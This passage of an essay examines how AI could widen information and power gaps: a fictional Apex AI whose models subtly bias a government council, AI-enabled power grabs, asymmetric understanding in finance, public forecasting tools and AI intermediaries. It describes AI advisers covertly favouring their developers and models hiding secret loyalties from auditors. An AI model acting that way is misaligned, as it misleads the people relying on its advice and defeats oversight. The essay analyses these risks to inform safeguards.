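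The greater danger may be that governments come to depend on a company's advice. In a fictional story from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies the analysis software for an American government council and holds three of the council's nine seats. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with its competitor Paradox, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory in the AI race, and the proposal fails. The models favour Apex's interests in ways too subtle for less advanced systems to detect.

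The obvious precaution of asking a second supplier fails in the story because most people's personal AI advisers come from either Apex or Paradox, and both companies want the merger. A council could do better by asking a supplier with opposite interests, or by running an older open model that neither company controls. The story works only if no such alternative is good enough, and at present several are.

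Shah and Dai disagree about whether companies or governments are the bigger concern. Shah thinks competition law already stops companies from gaining too much power, and worries more about a government that its people can no longer control. Dai replies that countries limit monopolies partly because they are inefficient, and AI could remove some of that inefficiency. Countries that still broke up their monopolies might then fall behind those that didn't. Shah doubts that economic competition puts so much pressure on countries, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear.

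Customers could lose out long before a company rivalled a government. Suppose ten people value a product at $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and it costs nothing to make. A monopolist that must charge everyone the same price can do no better than $50, which sells six units and earns $300. Those six buyers value the product at $450 in total, so they are $150 better off. Dai notes that a seller who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge just under that amount. The monopolist would then sell to all ten people and earn nearly $550, leaving the buyers with almost no gain.

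### Rulers and citizens

A ruler who wants to seize more power needs helpers, and any of them might reveal the plan. If a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, each with an independent 0.5% chance of warning somebody, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, that chance would be about 90%. Bostrom saw the same advantage in a project without disgruntled employees, and it could matter more inside countries than between them.

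80,000 Hours describes three developments that could reinforce each other. A small group might use AI to take control of a government, for example through military systems trained to obey one person. Automation might make a few companies so rich that governments depend on them for revenue and no longer need productive, tax-paying citizens. Most people might also lose the ability to see what is happening, which it calls epistemic interference.

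Some of that interference could happen without anybody planning it. If AI changes the economy every few months, an election every four years gives voters little control, and only people with the best systems can keep up. People may also rely on AI advisers whose training has biased them slightly towards their developers' interests. 80,000 Hours admits that this is the least studied of the three developments and that people may be hard to manipulate.

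AI could also help rulers get accurate information, which has long been difficult because subordinates who fear punishment tend to report what the ruler wants to hear. KGB officers abroad similarly sent Moscow the alarming signs it had asked for. A dictator could use an AI system that reads citizens' messages directly to learn how unpopular a policy is before people protest. The dictator might respond to this forecast by dropping the policy or by arresting the likely organisers.

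Citizens have some advantages as well. A would-be dictator may hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on their owner. Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would also lose if a tiny group took over, so they have good reason to cooperate once they notice the danger. But they need evidence to notice it. A citizen can use a free model to compare a budget with a minister's promises in a few minutes, but only if the ministry publishes the budget.

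### When nobody can read the reasoning

So far, the better-informed party has known something the other could have understood if told. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a different situation, asymmetric understanding. One party can predict how the other will respond, but the second party's best picture of the first is systematically wrong because it can't translate how the first decides into concepts it knows.

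More disclosure may not fix asymmetric understanding the way it can fix ordinary asymmetric information, where a buyer who is told that a used car's gearbox is cracked knows what that means. A company could disclose every number inside its trading model and every step of a calculation, and a human reader still might not learn the reason for a sale. The model's explanation is another output and may not describe what caused the sale.

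Yardley's codebreaking worked partly because Tokyo had written its lowest acceptable ratio in a telegram. If Japan had instead sent an AI negotiator that had learned from thousands of practice conferences and had no fixed limit, there would have been no number to intercept. But an enemy who stole a copy could have made it thousands of imaginary offers and seen which ones it accepted, so secrecy about the model would still have mattered.

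Brunnermeier's main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had evaluated the position more accurately than they had, but the asymmetry disappeared once they worked out the point of the move. People can therefore catch up, though a trader or general may not have time to do so before the next move.

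This kind of asymmetry arises when a system understands its opponents and changes its behaviour in response to them. A lack of explanation alone doesn't create it. Doctors could safely use aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained in depth how it worked, because its effects were stable and it didn't adapt to them. A system that behaves erratically doesn't create this asymmetry either, since it understands nothing.

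Brunnermeier expects central banks to be at a disadvantage in such a world. They are sometimes deliberately vague about what they will do, but an AI trained on decades of their speeches and decisions may be able to work out their plans anyway. He concludes that only true randomisation would remain robust, just as the defender with the coin beat a far more capable attacker by acting at random. He recommends simpler rules and separate markets where people could still trade if the AI-driven ones failed.

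The paper presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and its overall view is that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. People still have private and local knowledge that models lack. But if the scenario is even partly right, the owner of the best AI may not fully hold the information advantage. A government that follows advice it can't interpret may beat its rivals for years without knowing why, and may be unable to tell when the advice has stopped serving its interests.

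### Spreading the benefit

The simplest way to narrow these gaps is to give the public good tools. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes three:

- **Forecasts on request:** A user asks an ordinary question, and the system turns it into precise ones, estimates the probabilities and explains how they might differ from what the user meant.
- **Automatic scenario planning:** The system simulates a decision hundreds of times and reports which choices changed the outcome.
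- **Open-source intelligence for everyone:** A reader clicks on a news story and sees the likely motives of the people involved, with the public evidence for each.

If many people see similar analysis, a government or company will find it harder to profit from their ignorance. Forecasting is the most promising of the three, because people can check the answers and publish a track record. Scenarios are harder to check, since nobody can judge a simulation of 2030 until that year. If everyone used one service, they could all make the same mistake at once.

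Forethought identifies several other ways the tools could fail. People with private information would stay ahead, and might reveal only the facts that lead the public system to a conclusion that suits them. Users might also trust a confident guess about somebody's motives. If accuracy keeps improving with more computing time, those who can pay for the most foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought is not certain, but its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm if many people had them.

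A trusted intermediary could help where the facts have to stay secret. Two companies, or two governments, could each tell a neutral AI system the least favorable terms they would accept, and the system would tell them only whether a deal was possible. AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia* argues more broadly for structured transparency, in which a system reveals specific facts and keeps the rest secret. States could use this for verification as well as bargaining.

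But even an honest intermediary can't make everyone tell the truth. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary and self-financing system can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private values. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best system completes a sale only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the system still captures 84% of the possible gains.

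An intermediary also learns both sides' secrets, which makes it an excellent target for espionage. Crypto AG's customers thought they were buying from a neutral Swiss company, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Users of an AI intermediary would want to inspect its software, and preferably to run it on hardware that both sides had checked. They would also want it to delete their data afterwards, but deletion is difficult to prove.

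Governments could oversee the services themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use them, auditing models for secret loyalties, and protecting employees who report abuses. Audits look particularly useful because they could also catch an AI pursuing goals that nobody intended. They work less well when the developer's best model is far more capable than anything the auditors have, since it might hide a loyalty too well for them to find.

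Intelligence agencies would be harder to oversee than companies, since even a determined group like Privacy International has to piece together what the agencies do from leaks and contracts. Officials with enough authority could cancel an inconvenient audit or use their new powers over AI companies to seize control themselves. 80,000 Hours warns that talking openly about such power grabs may start a scramble for power if each group fears that another will move first.

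It therefore recommends giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the most capable systems when public release would be too dangerous. This seems better than trusting a single regulator, because one body can check another's conclusions. But wider access also gives foreign spies more places to steal the model from.
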